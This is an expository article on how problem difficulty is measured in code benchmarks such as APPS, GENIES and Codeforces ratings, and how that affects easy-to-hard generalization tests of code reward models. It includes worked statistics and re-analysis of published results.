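# Measuring problem difficulty in code benchmarks used to test evaluator generalization

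## What an easy-to-hard test of a code evaluator is

A language model can write many different programs for the same problem, some correct but often most of them wrong. An evaluator is a second model, trained to score how likely each program is to be correct without running it. Papers also call it a "reward model" or "verifier". In an easy-to-hard test, researchers train an evaluator only on easy programming problems and then measure how well it picks out correct programs for hard ones. Doing well is called easy-to-hard generalization. Interest in it comes from AI safety, because people can check AI output on easy tasks but may soon be unable to check it on hard ones.

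An easy-to-hard test needs a difficulty measure, which is a rule that orders problems from easy to hard. Researchers have used several, and a result under one measure may not hold under another.

### A contest problem and two programs

The problems mostly come from programming contests or practice websites for them. A contest problem has a statement in ordinary language, usually a worked example or two, and a set of hidden tests. Each test pairs an input with the output a correct program must print. On CSES, a practice site, a submission counts as correct only if it passes every test, usually within one second and 512 MB of memory per test, according to *Investigating the Energy Consumption of C++ and Java Solutions* (2024).

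Here is a small invented problem. The input is a list of between 2 and 200,000 whole numbers, some of them possibly negative. Print the largest sum that two numbers at different positions can make. The statement gives one example: for 3 9 4 9 the answer is 18. One program sorts the list and adds the last two entries:

```python
numbers = [int(x) for x in input().split()]
numbers.sort()
print(numbers[-1] + numbers[-2])
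```

Another goes through the list once and keeps the two largest values so far:

```python
numbers = [int(x) for x in input().split()]
first = second = 0
for x in numbers:
    if x > first:
        first, second = x, first
    elif x > second:
        second = x
print(first + second)
```

Both programs print 18 on the example, and the one with the loop looks, if anything, more careful. But its two running values start at zero, so for −3 −5 −4 it prints 0 instead of −7. It fails on every list with fewer than two non-negative numbers. If one hidden test in twenty contains such a list, the program's test pass rate (the share of a problem's tests that it passes) is 95%, but the contest still rejects it. A wrong program that passes most of the tests is called a near-miss program.

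The time limit rules out programs that are correct but too slow. A program that adds up every pair always gives the right answer, but 200,000 numbers make about 20 billion pairs, and Python can't get through them in a second. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's Codex model, reports that such programs were common among Codex's answers to contest problems.

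Results over a whole set of problems can be scored by average test pass rate or by strict accuracy, the share of problems for which the submitted program passes every test. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2021) introduced a set of 10,000 contest-style problems and reported both scores, which can differ widely. The best model tested, GPT-Neo, passed about 15% of the tests on the easiest problems and fully solved about 4% of those problems. Strict accuracy is the better measure for an evaluator that has to tell the sorting program from the loop, because partial credit would give it almost as much credit for choosing the loop.

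### How researchers train an evaluator, and what they do with it

The standard method for training an evaluator comes from work on school arithmetic problems. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) first trained a generator, the model that writes candidate solutions. They sampled 100 solutions from it for each training problem and labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer alone. Then they trained a separate model to predict the label. An evaluator trained only on whether the final result is correct is called an outcome reward model.

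For a new problem, the generator again writes 100 solutions, the evaluator scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. This method is called best-of-N, here with N = 100. In Cobbe and colleagues' experiments, it helped about as much as making the generator 30 times larger.

Inala, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers*, applied the same method to programs. They sampled 100 programs for each APPS training problem, labeled each one by running it on the tests, and trained a classifier whose score is its estimate of P(correct | problem, program). Their best versions also learned to predict what kind of error a program would produce. Researchers need the tests only to build the training data. The trained evaluator works without them, which is useful because in everyday software work there may be no tests, the program may depend on missing files, and running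 unknown code can do damage. An evaluator can also be faster. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, report one that does about as well as a method based on generated tests, with a tenth of the delay.

Zhu and colleagues train on pairs of programs for the same problem, one correct (c⁺) and one wrong (c⁻). The evaluator gives each a score r, and training pushes up the probability

P(c⁺ preferred to c⁻) = σ(r(c⁺) − r(c⁻)),

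where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A lead of one point gives a probability of about 0.73, and equal scores give 0.5. Only the gap between the scores matters, and that is enough for best-of-N, which compares programs for one problem at a time.

Zhu and colleagues label a program correct only if it passes every test. AceCodeRM, an earlier code evaluator, was trained under a looser rule that counted any program with a pass rate above 80% as correct. Under that rule, the faulty loop above would enter the training data as a correct program. When Zhu and colleagues trained an evaluator on labels of this kind, it did worse at best-of-N.

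No evaluator can make best-of-N succeed if none of the N programs is correct, which is more likely on hard problems. Inala and colleagues found that Codex solved about 4% of APPS problems with one program each, while for 24% of them at least one of 100 programs was correct. Their evaluator raised the single-submission success rate from 26% to 39.6% on a validation set, but only from 3.8% to 4.5% on the test set. They had built the validation set from problems that Codex solved at least once in 100 tries, so each one had a correct program for the evaluator to select.

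A larger number of candidates, N, raises the highest accuracy an evaluator could reach, but it also gives the evaluator more chances to choose a wrong solution. In Cobbe and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates and then fell, probably because a large enough set includes wrong solutions that score very well. Two evaluators are therefore comparable only at the same N and with the same generator.

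### Why train on easy problems only

An easy-to-hard test leaves hard problems out of the training data to imitate a situation that researchers expect to face. Training on those problems as well should give a better evaluator, but reliable labels for them may not be available. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, point out that even people with or working towards a doctorate can be wrong as much as 40% of the time on highly specialised physics questions. Labels from such people are expensive and sometimes wrong, and problems beyond any expert would have no labels at all. Researchers would then have to train the evaluator on easier problems, where the labels are good, and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones.

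Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, hoped that evaluators in particular would generalize from easy problems to hard ones. They reasoned that judging a solution is easier than producing one, so an evaluator trained on easy problems may still be useful on problems too hard for a generator with the same training. They took competition mathematics problems graded from 1 to 5 and gave their models solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. They also ran a smaller version on code, training evaluators on the introductory problems of APPS.

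*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a more recent statement of the motive. It considers AI agents that do safety research, much of which consists of judgements that people get systematically wrong. One of the two remedies it discusses is to train the agents on tasks that are easier to supervise and rely on generalization. The paper adds that nobody can then measure performance on the tasks that matter. Researchers would have to predict it, and the evidence for such a prediction can only come from experiments where they know the answers to the hard tasks but withhold them.

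Code suits an easy-to-hard test because the tests supplied with contest problems can check solutions to the hardest problems about as mechanically as solutions to the easiest. The experimenter can withhold the labels for hard problems while training the evaluator, then use them to score its choices. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, observes that evidence on rewards that scale beyond human checking still comes mostly from mathematics and code, because outcomes there are easy to check.

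Relying on tests limits what a result on code can show. Contest problems are hard to solve but not hard to check when tests are available, while Bowkis and colleagues worry about work that has no such check and on which experts may disagree. A good result on code is evidence that an evaluator's skill carries over from easy problems to hard ones of the same kind, but much weaker evidence that it carries over from checkable work to uncheckable work. Hase and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own study, which could include only hard questions that people had managed to label reliably.

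The hidden labels are not perfect either. Some APPS test problems have only two tests, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept many of these because competition problems were scarce. They checked by hand the 12 two-test problems that GPT-Neo had apparently solved and found that 8 of the 12 programs were wrong. They put the error rate below 1% by dividing by all of the nearly 900 two-test problems. When the labels are used to score an evaluator, the share of programs labeled "correct" that are actually wrong is more worrying, and it was two thirds in this small sample.

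### The steps of the experiment

The experimenter chooses a difficulty measure, scores every problem with it, and splits the problems into easy and hard. For continuous measures, Hase and colleagues called problems up to the 30th percentile easy and those from the 70th percentile hard, and left out the middle. For coarser measures, they chose the cutoffs by hand. For example, they counted arithmetic problems with two or three steps as easy and those with six to eleven as hard. Sun and colleagues split their problems between levels 3 and 4, with no gap. A gap seems preferable when there are enough problems, because it removes borderline cases that a slightly different measure would have put on the other side.

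Next, the experimenter collects labelled programs for the easy problems and trains the evaluator on them. The generator then writes N programs for each hard test problem, the evaluator picks one, and the experimenter checks it against the hidden tests. The resulting strict accuracy is hard to interpret alone. An accuracy of 70% could mean that the hard problems were not very hard, or that the generator was so good that a random pick would have done nearly as well. So the experimenter runs two more evaluators on the same candidate programs. One has had no training for the task, such as a language model that is only prompted to judge the program. The other was trained on hard problems, using labels that the easy-trained evaluator never received.

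Hase and colleagues combine the three results into one number, the Supervision Gap Recovered:

Supervision Gap Recovered = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

"Easy", "Hard" and "Unsupervised" describe the training, and all three accuracies are measured on hard test data. Suppose that best-of-N reaches 55% strict accuracy with the untrained evaluator, 70% with the one trained on easy problems and 75% with the one trained on hard problems. Training on easy problems raised accuracy by 15 points and training on hard problems raised it by 20, so the ratio is 15/20 = 0.75. A value of 0 means that easy training didn't improve accuracy on hard problems, and 1 means that it helped as much as hard training. Hase and colleagues applied the formula to models that answer questions themselves, where most values fell between 0.7 and 1, but the formula isn't specific to that use.

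Accuracies of 1%, 4% and 5% also give a ratio of 0.75, though few people would call that evaluator useful. The ratio also depends partly on which floor the experimenter chooses. If a random pick among the candidates scores 45% in the example above, using that as the floor raises the ratio to 0.83 with no change in the evaluator. The ratio is least reliable when its denominator is small. With 100 hard test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of four or five points, so if hard training gains only a few points over no training, the ratio can take almost any value.

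This measure can also exceed 1. Sun and colleagues decided against a measure of this type because their models trained on easier problems sometimes beat those trained on the full range, leaving no gap to recover.

The hard-trained evaluator is a questionable upper limit for code because it has to learn from programs written for hard problems, which the generator seldom solves. Even over the full range of APPS training problems, Inala and colleagues had between 5 and 40 wrong programs for every correct one, depending on the generator. The shortage is presumably worse on the hard problems alone. An experimenter who gives both evaluators the same number of programs, as Hase and colleagues did with 160 training examples each, may still give the hard-trained one far fewer correct programs. That would lower the "Hard" figure and make the easy-trained evaluator look better than it is.

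### Which problems are the hard ones?

An easy-to-hard test needs a measure of difficulty to separate easy problems from hard ones. The simplest is the dataset tier, a label such as "introductory" or "competition" that a dataset's makers attach to each problem. A problem rating puts difficulty on the same scale as contestants' skill, so a contestant whose rating equals the problem's has an even chance of solving it. The human solve rate is the share of people attempting a problem who solve it. Solution length treats problems with longer correct programs as harder. Difficulty can also be estimated from models' results, using either the share of a generator's programs that are fully correct or item response theory, a statistical model that estimates problem difficulty and solver ability together from a table of right and wrong answers. Release date doesn't measure difficulty, but it should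 be included as a control because a model's training data may already contain older problems and their solutions.

These orderings may not agree. Hase and colleagues compared seven measures on question-answering data and found fairly low correlations between them. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, sort conflicting studies by the question "Difficult for whom?" and find that human difficulty ratings are often a poor guide to what language models get wrong. If an evaluator recovers 0.75 of the gap between tiers, that result applies to one particular set of hard problems. Dividing the same pool by rating or length instead would replace some of those problems with others from the easy tier, and the evaluator might then recover a different fraction of the gap.

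## APPS tiers and the reward models trained on introductory problems

Each of the 10,000 contest-style problems in APPS has one of three difficulty labels: introductory, interview or competition. Sun and colleagues used these tiers for their easy-to-hard test on code, so the meaning of their result depends on how the tiers differ.

### How APPS assigned its tiers

Hendrycks and colleagues collected the problems from seven websites: AtCoder, CodeChef, Codeforces, Codewars, HackerRank, Kattis and LeetCode. Each site grades difficulty on its own scale, so they had to convert the grades into three common categories. They published cut-offs only for Kattis, where a problem with a difficulty below 3 is introductory, one between 3 and 5 is interview, and one above 5 is competition.

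Hendrycks and colleagues also describe what each tier was meant to capture. Most programmers with one or two years of experience should be able to solve an introductory problem, such as counting the vowels in a string, without a complicated algorithm. Interview problems match the questions that companies ask in technical interviews, and may need data structures such as trees or graphs. Competition problems match those in the hardest school and university contests, such as the International Olympiad in Informatics. Hendrycks and colleagues report no check of these descriptions, such as giving a sample of introductory problems to programmers with a year's experience.

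A problem in a high tier can have a short solution. The only interview problem that GPT-3 solved in the APPS paper's tests describes a game in which two players take turns subtracting from a number n. The first player may subtract only even numbers, the second may subtract only odd ones, and a player who can't move loses. If n is even, the first player subtracts all of it and wins. If n is odd, the first player either can't move or leaves an odd number, which the second player subtracts to win. A correct program only has to check whether n is even. All of the difficulty is in finding this rule, and someone who already knows it could judge a program at a glance.

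The tiers are unevenly divided between training and test data. Hendrycks and colleagues give the totals and the test counts, and the training counts follow by subtraction:

| Tier | Training problems | Test problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 2,639 | 1,000 | 3,639 |
| Interview | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Competition | 361 | 1,000 | 1,361 |

An evaluator trained only on introductory problems can use more than half of the training set. The two upper tiers together have 2,361 training problems, enough to train a second evaluator on hard problems for comparison, but 85% of them are interview problems. Interview problems also make up 60% of the test set, so they dominate any score for the whole set or for "hard" problems as a group.

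### What else changes with the tier

The seven sites differ in more than difficulty. If some supply mostly easy problems and others mostly hard ones, moving from one tier to the next also changes the mix of sites. Hendrycks and colleagues published no breakdown of sites by tier, but an even spread seems unlikely because the sites serve different purposes. Codewars offers short exercises for practising a programming language, while Codeforces and AtCoder run rated contests.

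The answer format also depends on the site a problem comes from. In APPS's standard input format, the solver writes a whole program that reads its input and prints an answer, like the two programs for the largest sum in the previous section. In the call-based format, the solver usually gets the first line of a function and completes it to return the answer. Hendrycks and colleagues don't report how the two formats are distributed across the tiers. If call-based problems are more common in the introductory tier, an evaluator trained mainly on short functions might misjudge a competition program because of the code that reads its input, even if it can judge the algorithm correctly.

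Problem statements also vary in style. In the examples Hendrycks and colleagues print, one tells a story about two named players, another introduces "a directed graph G with N vertices and M edges" with no story, and a third describes a laser in a room of mirrors and provides a function header. They kept the original wording and left mathematical notation in its typesetting code, so a model has to handle each site's conventions.

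The number of tests per problem is the difference most likely to affect a measured result. APPS test problems have 21.2 tests on average, but 890 have only two and another 765 have three, together a third of the test set. The two-test problems come mainly from Kattis. Hendrycks and colleagues kept them because competition problems were scarce, which suggests that they are concentrated in the competition tier. If so, strict accuracy is easier to achieve by luck in that tier. Training problems have even fewer tests, roughly five each, because about 106,000 of the 131,777 tests in APPS belong to the test set. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the split partly to increase the number of tests in the test set. Labels produced by running introductory training programs on these tests are therefore weaker than the phrase "easy problems with trusted labels" suggests.

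The APPS paper's own results suggest that the tiers don't form a single scale, because the order of the introductory and interview tiers changes with the scoring rule. The interview tier was easier by average test pass rate, with the larger GPT-2 passing 7.4% of the tests on introductory problems and 9.1% on interview problems. It was harder by strict accuracy, as the same model solved 1.3% of introductory problems and 0.7% of interview problems. The smaller GPT-2 and GPT-3 show the same reversal, although GPT-3 solved so few problems that its figures mean little. One possible reason is that more interview problems have only a few possible answers, such as YES or NO, which a wrong program can often guess. Differences in format could also contribute.

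Hendrycks and colleagues also measured BLEU, which scores how closely a text matches a reference based on shared sequences of words. GPT-Neo's programs scored 27.1 against human solutions on introductory problems, 29.1 on interview problems and 29.3 on competition problems, while its strict accuracy fell from 3.9% to 0.6% to zero. Its programs for harder problems thus looked slightly more like human ones but were correct much less often. The rise in BLEU could be partly an artefact, because they took the closest match among all the human solutions to a problem, and a problem with more solutions offers more chances of a close match. But an evaluator that relies on a program's general appearance would face a different task in each tier.

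Comparing tiers within one site could remove some of these confounds. Kattis would be the natural choice because its cut-offs are public and all its problems use one difficulty scale. A drop in an evaluator's accuracy from one Kattis tier to the next would be easier to attribute to difficulty than a drop across all of APPS, if the problems also had similar numbers of tests.

### The coding experiment of Sun and colleagues

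Sun and colleagues drew a test set of 500 problems from the APPS test data: 100 introductory, 300 interview and 100 competition, the same proportions as in the full test data. They used Meta's Code Llama programming models with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one copy as a generator and another as an outcome reward model, both on introductory problems only. The reward model then chose one program from 1, 4 or 16 produced by the generator. The best-of-1 row gives the accuracy of a single random program, since the reward model had no alternatives to choose from.

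For comparison, they also ran two generators with greedy decoding, one trained on introductory problems and the other on all three tiers. Greedy decoding always selects the most probable next token, so each generator produces one fixed program per problem.

Their results are percentages, but many of the percentages stand for very few problems. Converted into numbers of fully solved problems, they are:

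| Model size | How the program was produced or chosen | Introductory (of 100) | Interview (of 300) | Competition (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Greedy, generator trained on all tiers | 17 | 7 | 2 |
| 7B | Greedy, generator trained on introductory | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| 7B | Best-of-1 | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| 7B | Best-of-4 | 14 | 12 | 0 |
| 7B | Best-of-16 | 19 | 15 | 3 |
| 34B | Greedy, generator trained on all tiers | 22 | 15 | 2 |
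| 34B | Greedy, generator trained on introductory | 21 | 18 | 1 |
| 34B | Best-of-1 | 21 | 10 | 0 |
| 34B | Best-of-4 | 24 | 26 | 1 |
| 34B | Best-of-16 | 30 | 32 | 3 |

Sun and colleagues count interview and competition problems together as hard, and conclude that a reward model trained only on introductory problems "significantly improves" performance on them. Going from 1 candidate to 16 raised the number of hard problems the 34B model solved from 10 to 35 out of 400. Of the 25 extra problems, 22 came from the interview tier and 3 from the competition tier.

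An exact paired test shows how strong the evidence is in each tier. It counts only the problems that one method solved and the other did not. In the competition tier, best-of-1 solved no problems and best-of-16 solved three, so all three differences favor best-of-16. If the evaluator had no skill on competition problems, each difference would be equally likely to favor either method, and all three would favor the same one with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. The test cases may also have accepted a wrong program, and a single such error would remove a third of the gain.

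The evidence for the gain on interview problems is much stronger. Sun and colleagues published only totals, so the number of problems that both methods solved is unknown. In the least favourable case, they solved none in common, so best-of-16 solved 32 problems that best-of-1 missed and missed 10 that best-of-1 solved. That gives a p-value of about 0.001, and any overlap would make it smaller.

However, best-of-1 is a rather weak baseline, because random sampling produced worse programs than greedy decoding here. The same 34B generator solved 18 interview problems with greedy decoding but only 10 with random sampling. Someone without an evaluator would presumably submit the greedy program, and the gain over that baseline is 14 problems instead of 22. The p-value for this smaller gain is between 0.0001 and 0.065, depending on how many problems both methods solved. For the smaller model, even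 the gain over best-of-1, from 8 interview problems to 15, has a p-value between 0.016 and 0.21. The claim of improvement on hard problems is therefore well supported for one tier and one model size, and the evidence is only suggestive elsewhere.

Average test pass rates complicate the competition result further. For the 34B model, the average on interview problems rose with more candidates, from 14.5% to 21.3% to 25.8%. On competition problems it rose from 4.4% at best-of-1 to 10.5% at best-of-4, then slipped to 10.0% at best-of-16, even though the number of fully solved problems rose from one to three. Those three problems contribute 3 points of the 10.0, so the average on the 97 unsolved problems was about 7%, compared with nearly 10% on the 99 unsolved at best-of-4. With more candidates, the evaluator apparently made worse choices on the competition problems it didn't solve. This doesn't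 necessarily count heavily against it, because an outcome reward model isn't trained to prefer a program that fails half of the tests to one that fails them all. The 7B model's average on competition problems, by contrast, rose from 8.1% to 11.3% between best-of-4 and best-of-16.

The evaluator could not succeed on some problems because none of the 16 programs was correct. In an appendix, Sun and colleagues report how many problems had at least one correct program. For the 34B model, 44 introductory, 55 interview and 8 competition problems did. Dividing the number of solved problems by these counts suggests that the evaluator found a correct program in about 68%, 58% and 38% of the cases where one existed. For the 7B model, the counts were 39, 28 and 6, and the shares were about 49%, 54% and 50%, so the share was no lower for competition problems than for introductory ones.

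These shares are rough. In the appendix, a single 34B program solves 16 interview problems and 2 competition problems, whereas the main table has 10 and 0, so the two tables probably come from different samples. The competition-tier shares are based on only eight and six problems. The shares also depend on how many of the 16 programs were correct, since one correct program among 16 is harder to find than five. Still, they are the closest thing in the study to a measure of the evaluator's skill in each tier, and it is unclear from them whether that skill declines.

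### What the experiment leaves out

The rows for training on all tiers refer to the generator alone, with greedy decoding and no evaluator. Sun and colleagues didn't train a reward model on interview and competition problems, or on all three tiers, so the experiment lacks the upper reference point needed to compute the Supervision Gap Recovered. An evaluator trained on every tier might have solved 33 interview problems, in which case introductory training would have been nearly as good as it could be, or it might equally have solved 50.

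The rows allow one comparison across types of supervision. The 34B generator trained on all tiers solved 15 interview problems, while the generator and evaluator trained only on introductory problems solved 32 together. This is encouraging for anyone short of labels for hard problems, but the all-tier generator produced one program per problem and had no evaluator, whereas the other system's evaluator chose among 16. Some of the difference comes from the extra computation.

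Sun and colleagues also didn't report a direct test of the evaluator on code. They could have counted how many programs it classified correctly in a balanced set of correct and incorrect programs from each tier. They ran a similar test for mathematics, where their 7B outcome reward model correctly classified 71.7% of solutions in a balanced set, but they didn't report separate figures for easy and hard problems.

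For mathematics, the researchers sampled 32 solutions per training question and kept the ratio of right to wrong solutions between 1:3 and 3:1 for each question. They don't give separate settings for code. If the same rule applied, any introductory problem that the generator never solved would have dropped out, because it had no correct program. The code evaluator would then have learned from the easier part of the introductory tier, and its training problems would be easier than the tier label indicates. That would make its success on interview problems more impressive, but it would also mean that the split depended partly on the generator's success rate.

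### The case for reading the result more favourably

Small counts can hide a real effect, and there are reasons to think the evaluator's skill did carry over. For both the 7B and 34B models, best-of-16 beat best-of-1 in all three tiers, and interview results improved at each step. The only reversal was a drop of two introductory problems for the 7B model at best-of-4. In the competition tier, each model went from solving no problems to solving three. Treating these as six independent successes would lower the p-value to 0.03, but both models attempted the same 100 problems and may have solved the same ones, so their results are not fully independent.

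The mathematics results of Sun and colleagues suggest the same conclusion with more data. Their evaluators, trained on levels 1 to 3, ranked up to 1,024 solutions for each of 500 test problems from all five levels. The 34B models reached 52.5% overall. The evaluators also helped more on hard problems than on easy ones when weighted voting, which submits the answer with the highest total evaluator score, was compared with majority voting, which submits the most common answer.

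They then used an evaluator as the source of reward in reinforcement learning, in which the generator learns from the scores its own solutions receive. For a 7B model, accuracy on levels 4 and 5 rose from 12.2% to 14.9%, or from 32 to 39 of the 262 such problems in the test set. After a similar run without the evaluator, in which the generator received rewards only for correct final answers to easy problems, the model solved 37. This comparison again favours the evaluator, but by two problems on the hard levels. Accuracy with the evaluator rose more on levels 1 to 3, from 28.2% to 45.4%.

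Work on mathematics suggests one reason why training on easy problems might carry over to hard ones. Sun and colleagues compared their outcome reward models with process reward models, which learn from labels for every step of a solution. The outcome models were trained only on whether final answers were right, but their scores agreed more closely with the step-by-step judgements than with the final-answer labels. An evaluator can learn to check whether one step follows from the last by training on easy problems, and a hard problem may consist largely of such steps. Programs don't divide as neatly into steps that can be judged separately. In the invented problem with the largest sum, every line of the faulty loop is reasonable given the starting values, and the error is a harmless-looking starting value of zero.

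The code experiment used best-of-N because programs have no short final answer to vote on unless someone runs them. In mathematics, weighted voting had outperformed best-of-N, which did about as well as majority voting. Sun and colleagues suspect that best-of-N needed stronger evaluators, and that the highest-scoring solution was sometimes a wrong one that the evaluator had overrated. The modest gains on code may therefore understate what the evaluators had learned.

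### The code shift in GENIES

An earlier study, *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* by Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), measured the accuracy of evaluators directly and got a less favourable result on code. It tested reward models on data unlike their training data, using 69 distribution shifts. Each shift pairs a source dataset, used to train the reward model, with a target dataset, used to test it. Every example contains an instruction and two responses, and the reward model has to give the better response the higher score. Random guessing gets 50% right. Because one response in each pair is always better, accuracy is not limited by a generator's failure to produce a correct response.

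Six of the shifts go from easy to hard, including one from the dataset code_easy to code_hard. Clymer and colleagues say that difficulty in this group corresponds to "the number of English-speaking people who are able to evaluate the task", whereas the APPS tiers depend on who can solve a problem. Defining difficulty by who can evaluate a task comes closer to the reason for running easy-to-hard tests, since many people may be able to check solutions to a problem they can't solve. The subtraction game is a mild example, because finding the rule takes some thought but the argument for it fits into two sentences.

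However, the definition is hard to use as a difficulty measure. Clymer and colleagues report no survey or estimate of how many people could evaluate the programs in either dataset. They list APPS among the datasets they used or drew on, but they give no rule in the main text or the appendix for dividing code problems into easy and hard. They may have used the APPS tiers, in which case the definition describes what they hoped the tiers would measure, and the split has all the weaknesses of the tiers.

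When they needed bad responses for shifts of this kind, they asked ChatGPT to write ones that failed to follow the instruction but were hard to recognise as poor. A student who checked a sample of 21 examples from their general code dataset agreed with all of the labels but found three examples faulty, including one where comments in the program pointed out the bugs. In most of their datasets that mix existing and generated text, only the bad responses come from ChatGPT. If that holds for the easy and hard code datasets too, a reward model could do well by detecting which programs ChatGPT wrote rather than whether they work.

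Clymer and colleagues summarise performance with a measure called elicitation, the fraction of the examples a model is capable of classifying correctly that it does in fact classify correctly:

elicitation = S / T

S is the accuracy on the target after training on the source. T, the "target-tuned capability", is the accuracy on the target after training on target data with whichever of their methods worked best. It plays the same role as the hard-trained evaluator in the Supervision Gap Recovered. A second measure subtracts the accuracy Z of an untrained baseline:

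differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

The baseline uses the language model before any training on the task and selects the response to which the model assigns the higher average probability per token. A positive value means that training on easy examples improved on this baseline, and a negative value means that training made the result worse.

Clymer and colleagues trained LLaMA-30B, an early Meta language model, as a reward model using LoRA, a standard method that adjusts a small set of added weights. Its differential elicitation for the shift from easy to hard code was −0.06. Four methods that work with the model's internal activations scored between about zero and −0.24, and random guessing scored −0.28.

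Clymer and colleagues show the accuracies behind these values only as points on a plot, but the published figures narrow them down. Random guessing has an accuracy of 0.5, so (0.5 − Z)/T = −0.28, which gives Z = 0.5 + 0.28T for the untrained baseline. The value of −0.06 for LoRA then gives S = 0.5 + 0.22T for the evaluator trained on easy code. T can't be above 1, and if it is at least as high as Z, it can't be below about 0.69. On that assumption, the evaluator trained on easy code was right on between 65% and 72% of the hard pairs, and the untrained baseline on between 69% and 78%. The upper ends are more likely, because Clymer and colleagues found T close to 1 for most of their shifts.

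Training on easy code produced an evaluator that was clearly better than chance on hard code, but the language model's own preferences were better still. The Supervision Gap Recovered therefore depends heavily on the choice of floor. If T is 1, the same evaluator scores 0.44 with random guessing as the floor and −0.27 with the untrained baseline as the floor.

The code shift is also one of 15 that Clymer and colleagues selected from their 69 for a benchmark, looking for variety and for cases where reward models did not generalize well after standard fine-tuning. They included only two of the six easy-to-hard shifts, the code one and one based on general instructions. They left out the four that cover science questions, mathematics, logical ranking and visual puzzles. On the visual puzzles, a model trained on easy examples reached 75% on much harder ones. Because poor generalization was a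 condition for selection, the negative result for code can't be used to estimate how easy-to-hard tests usually turn out. The deficit is also small enough that a different sample of problems might have produced a positive result.

The GENIES result and the coding experiment of Sun and colleagues conflict less than they appear to, because they use different baselines. Sun and colleagues compared their evaluator with a randomly sampled program, and by that standard the GENIES evaluator also succeeded. The closest equivalent to the GENIES baseline in their experiment is greedy decoding, which relies on the generator's own probabilities. Their 34B evaluator beat greedy decoding by 14 interview problems, although this again compares 16 programs with one. The wrong programs also differed, since those in Sun and colleagues' experiment contained the generator's unintended mistakes, while those in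 GENIES contained errors that ChatGPT had made on purpose and tried to hide.

Both are early results from models that much stronger ones have since replaced. Code Llama 34B solved 13% of the 500 problems even with 16 attempts and an evaluator to choose among them. Clymer and colleagues trained on no more than about 650 examples per dataset, and stored LLaMA-30B in a compressed form that they thought lowered accuracy by around 5%. A current model would know far more about programming to begin with, which could make an evaluator trained on easy problems better at judging hard ones. It would also do better without that training, so the training would have a higher baseline to beat.

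## Codeforces ratings, human solve rates and solving time

Contest sites record who solved each problem and when. These records allow finer measures of difficulty than the three APPS tiers, the simplest being the solve rate.

### Solve rates depend on who tries the problem

Suppose that 900 beginners and 100 experts attempt problem A, and 82 of the beginners and 99 of the experts solve it. The solve rate is 181 out of 1,000, or 18%. The beginners look at problem B and decide not to attempt it. All 100 experts attempt it and 76 succeed, so its solve rate is 76%. The experts, who are the only people to attempt both problems, did worse on B, but its higher solve rate makes it look much easier than A.

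Practice sites are especially prone to this distortion because users choose their own problems. *An Evaluation of LLM Code Generation Capabilities Through Graded Exercises* (Barbero Jiménez, 2024) explains that Codewars users get a description, a function outline and some public tests, and complete an exercise by writing a program that passes both those tests and a larger hidden set. The completion rate is the share of users who finish an exercise after starting it. A hard exercise that only experienced users open can easily have a higher completion rate than a simple one that newcomers start and abandon.

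LeetCode's acceptance rate is the share of submissions that pass, not the share of people who solve the problem. Someone who submits three wrong programs and then a correct one has solved the problem, but those four submissions have an acceptance rate of 25%. A problem with an easily forgotten special case, such as a list of negative numbers, can therefore have a low acceptance rate even if nearly everyone eventually solves it.

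Solve rates from different contests also can't be compared directly when the entrants differ in ability. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) collected problems from American school mathematics contests, whose organisers publish the share of entrants who solved each problem. The contests range from one for younger pupils to an olympiad-level tournament. A problem that 40% of entrants solve at the tournament is presumably much harder than one that 40% solve in the junior contest. Ding and colleagues used item response theory to put the problems on one scale, which required assuming that the students who enter a given level of contest are equally able from year to year.

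### How a problem rating corrects for the contestants

Codeforces gives every contestant a rating that rises or falls after each contest, and it rates problems on the same scale. As Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, equal ratings mean an even chance of success. For other contestants, the standard formula is the one that the Elo system uses to predict chess results. If the contestant's rating is r and the problem's is d, then

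P(solve) = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400)).

A contestant rated 1600 has a 91% chance of solving a problem rated 1200, a 50% chance at 1600 and a 9% chance at 2000. Each 400-point increase in a problem's rating cuts the odds of solving it by a factor of ten.

Contestants already have ratings when a contest begins, so d is the only unknown for a new problem. Adding up P(solve) over everyone who attempted the problem gives the expected number of solvers, and the natural estimate of d is the value that makes this equal the actual number. This value also makes the observed results most probable under the formula.

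In the invented example, suppose the beginners are rated 1000 and the experts 2200. For problem A, the formula predicts 235 solvers if d is 1300 and 146 if d is 1500. At 1400 it predicts 181, which matches the actual number. For problem B, it predicts the actual number of solvers, 76, if d is 2000. B is therefore rated 600 points above A, although its solve rate was four times as high.

Ratings also depend much less than solve rates on who counts as having attempted a problem. If the 900 beginners had taken part in the same contest and counted as failing problem B, its solve rate would drop from 76% to 7.6%. Its rating would rise by only about 20 points, because the formula gives each beginner a very low probability of solving it.

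### What a rating still absorbs

The correction works less well when strong contestants fail for reasons unrelated to the problem. Suppose B is the last problem in a contest and half of the experts run out of time before reaching it. Only 38 of the 100 contestants solve it, and the fitted rating rises from 2000 to about 2285. Organisers usually put the problems they expect to be hardest at the end, so time pressure probably inflates ratings most at the upper end of the scale. An evaluator scores finished programs without a contest clock, so this inflation shouldn't make a problem's programs any harder to evaluate.

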